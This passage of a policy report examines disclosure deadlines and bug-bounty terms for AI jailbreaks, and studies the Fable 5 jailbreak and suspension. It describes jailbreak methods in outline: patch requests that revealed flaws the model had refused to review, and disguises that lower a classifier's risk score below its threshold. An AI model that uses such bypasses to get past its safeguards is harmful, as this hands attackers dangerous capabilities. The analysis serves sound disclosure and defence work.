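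| Finder | Normal deadline | Extra time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days | 14 days, if the patch was due by day 104 | Project Zero, at the vendor's request |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | None, apart from rare exceptions | Project Zero |
| Trail of Bits | 90 days | 14 days, or more in exceptional cases | Trail of Bits |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | No fixed amount | Zero Day Initiative |
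| Mindgard | 30 or 90 days | Up to 30 days, renewable | Mindgard |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 14 days, or more in extenuating circumstances | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | None | Not needed | The vendor, unless OpenAI invokes an exception |

OpenAI's approach is the only one in the table that normally requires both sides to agree before publication. A vendor that stays in contact but withholds consent can delay publication until OpenAI decides the vendor has not been diligent.

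### Whether the secret will last

An extension is worth granting only if the flaw is likely to stay secret for the extra time. In April 2026, open-source maintainers argued about this on oss-security, a public mailing list. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started the discussion. Jeremy Stanley coordinates security reports for several large projects and was receiving a stream of them from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could find the same bugs as easily, and to stop keeping them private.

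Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, had evidence for that assumption because independent groups were reporting the same flaw to the company while it was still secret. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, a guide to reporting flaws, tells anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because such bugs tend to reach the maintainers from several researchers at once, often on the same day. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty programme now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Google doesn't give the total number of reports, which has presumably also risen, so this figure doesn't show how much more likely any single bug is to be found by more than one person.

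Secrecy also burdens the people doing the repairs. Stanley's projects already had a 90-day maximum, but Stanley found that handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks, because overworked developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services for help with the fix. If the reports were public, more volunteers could share the work. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, also argues that "embargoes now play against security."

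Dahlman (2026) objected that a small model on a home computer can find some bugs, while finding others costs a company like Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. He added that ending secrecy would not produce fixes any sooner, because it would interrupt maintainers with more emergencies. Tarreau replied to the general point about cost that a determined researcher can run a small model several times and eventually find the bug. Stanley remained undecided on the principle, but would go on reminding colleagues to keep a report secret only when necessary.

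GNOME, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, considered publishing suspected AI-generated reports immediately but instead cut its deadline from 90 days to 30. According to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*, GNOME's security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, explained the cut by saying that maintainers either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or didn't fix it within 90 days. This is his impression, without figures, and it doesn't match Project Zero's record, where 238 fixes arrived in the two weeks after day 90. Large vendors with monthly release schedules may time their fixes to the deadline, while volunteers may either fix a bug soon or leave it unfixed.

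Rediscovery is a worry for jailbreaks too, since huge numbers of people experiment with the same few models. The argument for asking the public to help is much weaker, because volunteers can repair open-source code, but only the developer can retrain a hosted model or change its classifiers. The kernel maintainers' compromise suits jailbreaks better. They want the bug report in public but ask the finder to share the reproducer (the file or program that triggers the bug) only in private, with a maintainer who requests it. This resembles announcing a jailbreak while withholding the technique.

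### Reasons to give a developer more time

None of these policies gives complete criteria for extending the disclosure deadline on an AI flaw. The criteria below are this report's own analysis, except where a policy is named.

Retraining is a good reason to extend a deadline if the developer can give a release date. Mindgard explicitly takes retraining into account, and Project Zero required a commitment to a date for its grace period. Without a date, almost any AI company could say at any time that it is retraining its model. The developer should also be able to say what it has changed to address the reported flaw, and to test an early version against that flaw before release.

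A developer's request for more time is stronger if an interim block is already working, and Mindgard makes this a condition of extra time for retraining. The block reduces the harm that can happen in the meantime. The researcher can also check it, and a block that has held for three weeks is better evidence of good faith than a promise. But the developer may come to treat the block as the whole repair and delay the retraining, so the extension should depend on both the block and progress on retraining.

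A flaw that affects several developers may need more time because all of them have to be told, and some will take longer than others. For such a flaw, Trail of Bits may bring in an outside coordinator, and Anthropic aims to notify all the affected projects before publishing. The extra time should be for coordination, with one date for everyone. If each new developer added 30 days, the slowest would decide when the other developers' customers could learn about the problem.

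No policy in the table mentions a fix that blocks too many legitimate requests, although this is a common problem with classifiers. Suppose a developer handles ten million ordinary requests a day and its new classifier wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of them, or 50,000 a day. Whether this justifies an extension depends on what the developer does in the meantime. If it leaves the strict classifier running while it builds a more precise one, the jailbreak stays blocked and a delay adds little risk. If it switches the classifier off to let those requests through, the jailbreak works again, and the developer is asking the researcher to keep quiet about a risk it has chosen to accept. It might have good commercial reasons for that choice, but its customers should hear about the risk on the original date.

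### Reasons to refuse

If the Zero Day Initiative can't reach a vendor, it may publish 15 business days after its first attempt at contact. HiddenLayer also shortens its deadline for vendors that don't reply. Anthropic keeps the original date but aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. Anthropic's approach is better for jailbreaks, because a vendor's failure to reply is no reason to give the public a working method sooner.

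A developer that answers politely but has no plan deserves little extra time. The Zero Day Initiative looks for "a reasonable statement as to why the vulnerability is not fixed", which is a low bar. A stricter test would be whether the developer can name something that will change by the end of the extension. If it can't, the researcher will probably face the same decision 30 days later.

Active misuse of a software flaw shortens the disclosure deadline, to seven days at both Google and Anthropic. The same rule suits prompt injection because its victims can act on a warning. Active misuse of a jailbreak justifies demanding an interim block within days and warning the authorities and the developer's customers, but it does not justify publishing the method. Mindgard's policy allows for this distinction, since in an emergency the company may issue "limited defensive guidance" early while it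 continues to work with the vendor.

The risk that somebody else will find a flaw during an extension depends on the rate of rediscovery, which a developer could estimate from duplicate reports. If the chance is 1 per cent each day, a 30-day extension has about a 74 per cent chance of passing without a second finder. Ten other people found the flaw that Himanshu Anand found in an online shop within six weeks. At that rate, the chance of 30 days passing without another finder is less than one in a thousand. Both calculations assume that people find the flaw independently and at a steady rate. The second finder may also be another honest researcher. Even so, a developer that has received ten reports of the same jailbreak can hardly argue for more time on the grounds that nobody else knows about it.

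Even if ten skilled people have each found a jailbreak, publishing it in a blog post could give it to ten thousand others who would use it. Duplicate reports are therefore a strong reason to stop delaying the public notice, but a weaker reason to release the prompts.

### A thirty-day extension, worked through

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak of one developer's hosted model on 1 March, and they agree on a sixty-day window that closes on 30 April. The jailbreak works nine times in ten. On 21 March the developer adds a classifier that reduces this to one time in 25, but the classifier also blocks many ordinary chemistry homework questions. On 20 April the developer asks for an extension to 30 May because it is retraining the model and expects to release the new version on 22 May.

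A 14-day grace period would end on 14 May, eight days too early. HiddenLayer's and Mindgard's 30 days would be enough, and the developer has a date and an interim block, so the researcher has good reason to agree. The following conditions are invented, though several borrow from the policies above:

1. The classifier stays on until the new model is live. The developer gives the researcher permission to try the jailbreak 100 times a week without losing the account.
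2. On 30 April, the original date, the two publish a short joint notice. It names the model and says that a universal jailbreak exists, that a partial block is in place and that a further repair is due in May. It leaves out the method.
3. By 15 May, the developer sends the researcher test results from the retrained model. If it has none, the extension ends that day.
4. The extension also ends if the method appears in public or the developer finds people using it for serious harm. The researcher may then publish a fuller account, but still without working prompts.
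5. There is no second extension unless both sides agree to one in writing.

At one success in 25, the researcher should see about four successes in each weekly test of 100 attempts. Twelve or more would happen by chance less than once in a thousand weeks, so that result would almost certainly mean the classifier had become weaker, perhaps because the developer had relaxed it to let the homework through. The researcher could then raise the matter in May instead of discovering it on the last day.

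The developer gives up some privacy under this agreement, because its customers learn on 30 April that a safeguard has failed. The researcher waits another month for credit for the full discovery, which can matter a great deal to someone whose career depends on publishing first. If the retrained model arrives on 22 May, the researcher has eight days to test it before writing the full account. If it is delayed until June, the researcher still publishes on 30 May, describing the type of attack and the developer's progress, but withholds the prompts until the model is in use.

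## Bounty programmes that set no publication date

Researchers can negotiate an extension only if they were already free to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information from their models, and they pay far more than 0DIN does. In return, researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to publish or share findings without consent. Neither company has announced when this restriction ends.

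### What the researcher signs

Researchers can apply to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) at any time of year through an online form. Anthropic invites those it accepts to join on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties. They get a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of Claude that matches the latest model and its protective classifiers. Participants try to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers across the list. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new one, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic announced a maximum of $25,000 for an earlier round, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

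Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", the questions, details of the classifiers or anything about the models they tested. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. Even after a fix, a finding can become public only if Anthropic publishes it or agrees to let the researcher do so. At 0DIN, by contrast, the secrecy is supposed to end once the flaw no longer matters.

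Researchers must sign the NDA to join, so they have to keep quiet even about a jailbreak that is too narrow to earn a reward. The programme also aims to collect jailbreaks already circulating in public, and an NDA protects very little in those cases.

OpenAI started with short contests. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that could get a model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, each from a fresh chat. For a second round that September, on GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) kept the same prize and also required that the prompt not set off its moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions to five. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contests into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience,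 and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them.

The number of questions strongly affects who gets paid. Suppose a prompt has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting a full answer to each question. It would get full answers to all the questions on a list of five in about 33 per cent of attempts, and on a list of ten in about 11 per cent. A researcher whose prompt gets answers to only four questions out of five earns whatever partial award OpenAI chooses to give, although an attacker might find that prompt almost as useful. OpenAI did not give the number of questions for the new programme in its July announcement.

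It doesn't describe the new NDA either. OpenAI used the same sentence in all three earlier rounds: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Barton-Cooper and Gleave still quoted it as OpenAI's rule in August 2026. The sentence has no exception for resolved findings and, unlike Anthropic's terms, doesn't mention asking for consent. Anyone hoping to publish after a fix would be safer having the right to do so written into the contract before signing.

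### Anthropic's other channels

Anthropic also runs an ordinary security bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code, which explicitly excludes jailbreaks. In the 7 May 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover". It asks researchers to coordinate the timing with it, and not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission.

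That isn't a deadline, and Anthropic doesn't explain what a researcher should do if the confirmation never comes. Even so, Anthropic wants to control only the timing of publication for a security flaw, while for a jailbreak it decides whether the researcher publishes at all. Anthropic does set deadlines for the flaws it finds in other people's software.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak but doesn't want to join the bounty can email Anthropic. The security bounty and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February 2025, give different addresses for this. Anthropic also has a public form, which it restricts to universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* still listed the form on 7 August 2026, so the company had apparently not withdrawn it, though the listing doesn't show whether anyone reads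 the submissions. Anthropic doesn't mention payment, an NDA or a reply time alongside the form.

The form or an email looks like the better route for someone who wants to remain free to publish. But Anthropic's promise not to take legal action covers only good-faith research that follows its security policies, which exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that trying to extract harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules. Someone who reports a jailbreak by email may therefore have no agreed disclosure window or clear legal protection. By August 2026, Anthropic had opened a separate, unpaid programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it did not require an NDA.

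### Why other bounties turn jailbreaks away

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns. The bounty accepts prompt injections that take over a user's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time. xAI has directed jailbreak reports to its safety team by email, outside its bounty, which pays up to $20,000 for a critical security flaw. Meta invites reports of privacy or security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract the training data, but doesn't mention jailbreaks.

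Google has explained its exclusion of jailbreaks more fully than the others. Its bounty team gave three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Second, it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters in a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. Third, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible".

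The first reason is weak for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because they would probably harm people other than the user. Duplicates are a real difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly avoided it by paying for jailbreaks that get a model to answer a fixed list of questions, though Anthropic still has to decide whether a jailbreak is new. The third reason shows that Google can't promise to eliminate jailbreaks, but it could still accept reports of them and block the worst.

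Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. The company told researchers that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct such reports to the feedback buttons inside Google's products, which record the model version and context that Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

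Google's feedback buttons are a sensible way to collect individual bad answers. But the valuable part of a universal jailbreak report is the method, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found nowhere to describe one when they tried the buttons. Google also didn't acknowledge their feedback or give them a way to track it.

Google is much more relaxed about publication of the AI flaws it accepts, saying "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks for reasonable notice and pays only researchers who have given it time to repair the flaw. Google does not buy reports of jailbreaks, which is the only reason that someone who publishes a jailbreak of a Google model has no bounty contract to break.

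### How common the exclusion is

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from lists in nine product categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they searched the bounty platforms, the web and the standard file in which many sites explain how to report a flaw, then checked the company's own site. They found policies or at least a security contact for 168 companies. The other 96, or 36 per cent, had no reporting channel.

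Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what these companies wrote into 422 passages and classified them by subject. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 100 passages to check that they applied the categories consistently, and they agreed closely.

Of the eleven policies that took a position on jailbreaks, eight excluded them. Ten companies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. The difference is roughly what one would expect if companies think of a flaw as something that harms their own users. The most common reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Only two companies argued that a patch was impossible.

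The 36 per cent figure overstates the problem for the models people usually jailbreak. Only 8 per cent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of sellers of data-science platforms. The figure for jailbreaks is more relevant but is based on just eleven policies. Piao and colleagues could not measure private bounties, through which OpenAI buys its jailbreaks, and their data end in August 2025.

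### The case against permanent secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs go well beyond what safety requires and mostly protect developers' reputations. Under the older custom in software, a researcher kept quiet for a few months and could still warn other affected companies privately. Today, a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak can sign an NDA and stay silent indefinitely or, as many do, post it on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

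Researchers outside the bounties can report jailbreaks for biological threats through Anthropic's public form, so the claim that they have nowhere to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is wrong, or at least too sweeping. The wider point holds, since the form covers only one developer and one kind of weapon.

They also object that developers grade their own failures. Anthropic decides what counts as substantial harm at its "sole criteria and discretion", using a rubric it hasn't published. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has an incentive to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, but Gleave says developers still dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act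 on any particular report. Gleave's account gives no dates or numbers, but Gleave has much better access than most researchers.

The most specific complaint is about xAI. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company's safety address to report a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. When the essay appeared the following August, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply.

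xAI may have read the email and blocked the method without telling anyone. Barton-Cooper doesn't report whether the jailbreak still worked, so the episode is good evidence that xAI failed to answer but not that it failed to fix the flaw. Even so, more than nine months is a very long time to leave a report of that kind unanswered, and an extension is impossible to negotiate with a company that doesn't reply.

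Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits encourages this sort of silence. Legal scholars have warned that a company's written record of a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence, so the company may prefer not to create one. This seems plausible as a general incentive, but the essay gives no evidence that xAI reasoned this way.

### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave would change

They propose four changes that each developer could make now:

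1. NDAs would still cover harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a disclosure period had run out. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Each developer would publish its severity rubric, in enough detail for a biosecurity expert, say, to judge whether a jailbreak met it. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.
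3. Bounties would run all year and cover more kinds of harm.
4. Developers would regularly share jailbreak data and ways to block attacks.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports.

The word "or" is the most important part of the first proposal, because without the disclosure period a developer could keep researchers quiet by never fixing anything.

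Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties now run all year. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to develop a published severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak gives attackers beyond what public tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could put it to practical use, and how easy it is to discover. Researchers can use these criteria to challenge a grade, but they still have no published scale for the biology bounties.

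### What stays dangerous after a fix

Anthropic's stated reason for its NDA is "to protect Program confidentiality". A better argument for developers to make is that a successful entry in a biology bounty contains detailed answers to questions about biological threats, and those answers are just as useful to an attacker after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. By contrast, a description of an old software flaw does little harm to users who have installed the patch.

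The prompt can also stay dangerous, because a small change in wording may get it past the new classifier, or it may work unchanged on another company's model. Developers have reason to keep the question list private too, because they can reuse it to test later models and it shows which information they consider most hazardous.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this, since their own version of the NDA would keep answers and full prompts secret. They disagree with the developers about whether a researcher may reveal that a universal jailbreak existed, when the developer heard about it and fixed it, and roughly how it worked. The danger of the answers is no reason to hide the jailbreak's existence or those dates. A rough description of the method is a harder case, because a skilled reader might be able to rebuild the attack from it. A developer could reasonably ask to check the wording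 before publication, within a fixed number of days.

Google's claim that jailbreaks need long-term work supports arguments both for and against a publication date. If a complete repair takes years, a researcher who has to wait for one may never publish. But if no individual repair lasts, publishing the method will always help some attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently think single reports are worth tens of thousands of dollars, so they must have some use for them. That use may be research as much as repair, since Anthropic's terms let it use submissions indefinitely for safety research and model development.

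Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute gave safeguard bounties a cautious welcome on 2 September 2025. They hoped that bounties would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned that sorting through reports could be a lot of work, and that a bounty doesn't in itself make a model safer. They advised companies to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique ID.

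Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two agencies want developers to have mature security and disclosure procedures first, because developers without them might mishandle the reports. An inbox that sends only automated replies would be inadequate. The agencies left some questions for further research, including how public a bounty should be, so neither side in the argument over NDAs can claim their support.

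### Why outsiders can't measure the repairs

To measure the time to fix, an outsider needs the dates of the report and the repair. Participants in Anthropic's bounty are unusually well placed to find both, because their free access is updated to the model and classifiers in current use. For example, if a participant reports a universal jailbreak on 1 March, retests it every day, and finds that it stops working on 21 March, the time to fix was 20 days by that test.

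Under the NDA, the participant can't publish that number. Anthropic's terms cover resolved jailbreaks, details of the safeguards and "any other information related to the Program" except its existence and the participant's own membership. OpenAI's terms cover communications, which would include any message acknowledging a report or announcing a fix. This secrecy keeps the prompt from attackers, but it also hides the dates of the acknowledgement and the fix, which would be of very little use to them.

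A developer can publish its own repair times, but readers would have to trust its selection. Suppose a developer receives ten reports in a year, fixes six of them in five days each and two in 90 days each, and has yet to fix the other two. If it announces only the six quick repairs, its average is five days. Including the two slow ones raises the average to about 26 days, which still leaves out the two unfixed flaws. The researchers who reported the other four flaws would know that the announcement was misleading, but their NDAs would prevent them from correcting it.

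Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. It could do this without releasing any prompts or answers. The figures would need to include reports that are still open and show whether the finder or only the developer had tested the fix. If a developer received only three reports a year, the individual times would be more useful than an average.

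Developers could object that attackers can use a count of open jailbreaks to choose which model to try first. Publishing the figures a few months late would reduce that risk. The legal worry is harder to remove, because a table of slow repairs might help a plaintiff. A developer that is slow to fix flaws is therefore unlikely to publish its repair times voluntarily.

For now, outsiders have to judge repair times from jailbreaks that became public in other ways, such as through government testing or researchers who never signed an NDA. Developers may well fix those faster than the ones reported through their private bounties, since other people are watching.

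## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak and a nineteen-day suspension

One such jailbreak became public in June 2026 because the US government acted on it. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, within three days of its release. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for nineteen days. Many of the dates are public, but not the two needed to calculate how long the fix took.

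### From release to return

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the version for everybody else, with classifiers that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

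| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. |
| Between 9 and 12 June | Amazon reports the jailbreak to Anthropic. The exact date is not public. |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials about it. |
| 12 June | At 1 p.m. officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The export-control order arrives at 5:21 p.m., and users lose access by about 10 p.m. |
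| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier. |

The government seems to have heard about the jailbreak partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

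Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier indication that the government considered Fable 5 a national security threat. Both could be true if the morning's conversations did not cover national security. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

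Amazon and Anthropic don't appear to have agreed on a disclosure window, and Amazon has not published its paper. Once officials knew about the jailbreak, Anthropic effectively had a 90-minute deadline, and missing it meant losing the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave sensibly propose letting researchers tell governments about jailbreaks, but developers now have reason to fear a private report to a government at least as much as a blog post.

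### Pliny's separate claim

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny published screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. No public evidence connects this claim with Amazon's report.

Anthropic disputed the reported jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It also distinguished the model's own refusals, which persistent users can often overcome, from its separately run classifiers, which it believed Pliny had not bypassed.

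The two sides were partly arguing about the meaning of "jailbreak", which ordinarily includes persuading a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. If Anthropic was right about the outputs, Pliny gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and publishing without notice did little harm. If Anthropic was wrong, the lack of notice left it no time to respond before the claim was public. SecurityWeek mentions no independent test that would settle the question.

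### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest public account of Amazon's paper is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, written by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the paper. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. The model refused. When they then asked it to fix the code, it produced patches, which they turned by hand into scripts for testing the repairs.

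A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in somebody else's software. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

This was a jailbreak, though a narrow one, because Fable 5 refused one request and then granted another that revealed much the same information. Moussouris argues that it was not a bypass, since finding, fixing and testing are part of defenders' everyday work.

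Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar case and asking the government to lift the controls.

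This is convincing about the flaws in Amazon's paper but less so about other flaws. Amazon had used known and planted flaws, which let its researchers check the model's answers. Their test could show that the request worked, but a Mythos-class model is valuable to an attacker because it can find difficult flaws that other models miss. Comparing models on easy flaws doesn't settle whether the same request would have found a difficult one. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how it tested this.

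### The case for the government's caution

On the night of 11 June, officials had to act without knowing the answer. Anthropic had warned for months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Amazon was now reporting a way past those safeguards, even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had a strong commercial reason to keep quiet. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that British government testers had also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

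A mistaken suspension would also have been easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to leave the model running, because Anthropic could switch the model back on but nobody could undo an attacker's discovery of a serious vulnerability. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

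These are good reasons for a pause of a few days while someone tested the technique on harder flaws, but much weaker reasons for a 90-minute ultimatum, which Anthropic says came with no details of the threat. They also don't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose trusted users already faced fewer safeguards.

The government may have had other motives. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune (2026) also mentions official concern about unauthorised Chinese access. It is hard to know whether the same jailbreak would have led to formal action if the model had come from a company the administration trusted.

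### The new classifier and what it blocks

Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The exact rate matters because someone who made 100 independent attempts would probably get past the classifier at least once if it blocked 99.1 per cent of them, but almost certainly would not if it blocked 99.99 per cent.

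Fable 5's classifiers also have what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores each request for risk from 0 to 100, dangerous requests score at least 80, and the classifier blocks anything above 60. A disguise that takes 30 points off the score would get a dangerous request through by lowering its score from 85 to 55. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, the classifier blocks the disguised request, but it also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 60. The same disguise would still get an ordinary search for security flaws through, by lowering its score from 65 to 35.

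The numbers are invented, but Anthropic puts Amazon's jailbreak in roughly that last position. It believes the technique unblocked something in the safety margin, far from the most dangerous requests. At launch, the margin was already much wider than for earlier models, and Anthropic warned that it would sometimes flag benign requests. The new classifier flags even more of them, particularly in routine coding and debugging.

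When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get them unless Opus 4.8's safeguards block the request. The classifier is useful mainly if the technique could have given users access to abilities that only Fable 5 has, and Anthropic had argued that it couldn't.

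This protection appears to have made Fable 5 worse at software engineering for ordinary users. Mercor, a company that runs AI benchmarks, retested the model in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. It solved 54.8 per cent of Mercor's software-engineering tasks at the first attempt, down about 10 points from June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3 per cent, so Fable 5 had lost about half its lead over the older model. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which fits its other results, since scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

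Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Contrary to her prediction, Anthropic did block it, but defenders were left with a weaker model, as she had warned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that attackers can use other models, while most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

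Anthropic later responded by checking who is asking, since a defender and an attacker may type the same words. In October 2026 it expanded a programme that blocks fewer requests from verified security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports results from 50 simulated multi-stage cyber operations on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. For a user with basic access, they blocked 46 at some point and the model completed the other four. For a user in the tier for professional attack testers, they blocked none and the model completed 34. Individual researchers can't join the tier for attack testers.

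The expansion came more than three months after Fable 5's return. Blocking the reported technique took far less time than working out how to let legitimate users back in. A researcher negotiating a disclosure window should treat the two separately, since only the block needs to be complete before anyone publishes.

### Why nineteen days is not the time to fix

The nineteen-day suspension does not measure how long Anthropic took to fix the flaw. Anthropic has not published when it received Amazon's report or when the classifier was ready, and Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first made contact. Anthropic might have finished the classifier in a week and spent the rest of June waiting for approval.

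Amazon was testing the newly released model, so its report should date from 9 June or later. The classifier was in the live product on 1 July, so no more than 22 days passed between the two. That period included negotiations in Washington and government tests of the new safeguards. According to the Miami Herald, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran those tests before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic declared the flaw fixed and the government accepted this, but neither appears to have published the test data.

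Twenty-two days is well within a 60-day window, and would also meet the 30-day deadline that Anthropic will impose on other companies for serious flaws from January 2027. But Anthropic had help from Amazon and the government, and its best public model was off the market. A developer whose product is still earning money may be in less of a hurry.

Users and third parties were exposed for a much shorter time. Fable 5 was available for less than four days before the shutdown, and after that nobody could use the jailbreak on it until the classifier was in place.

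### A scale for severity

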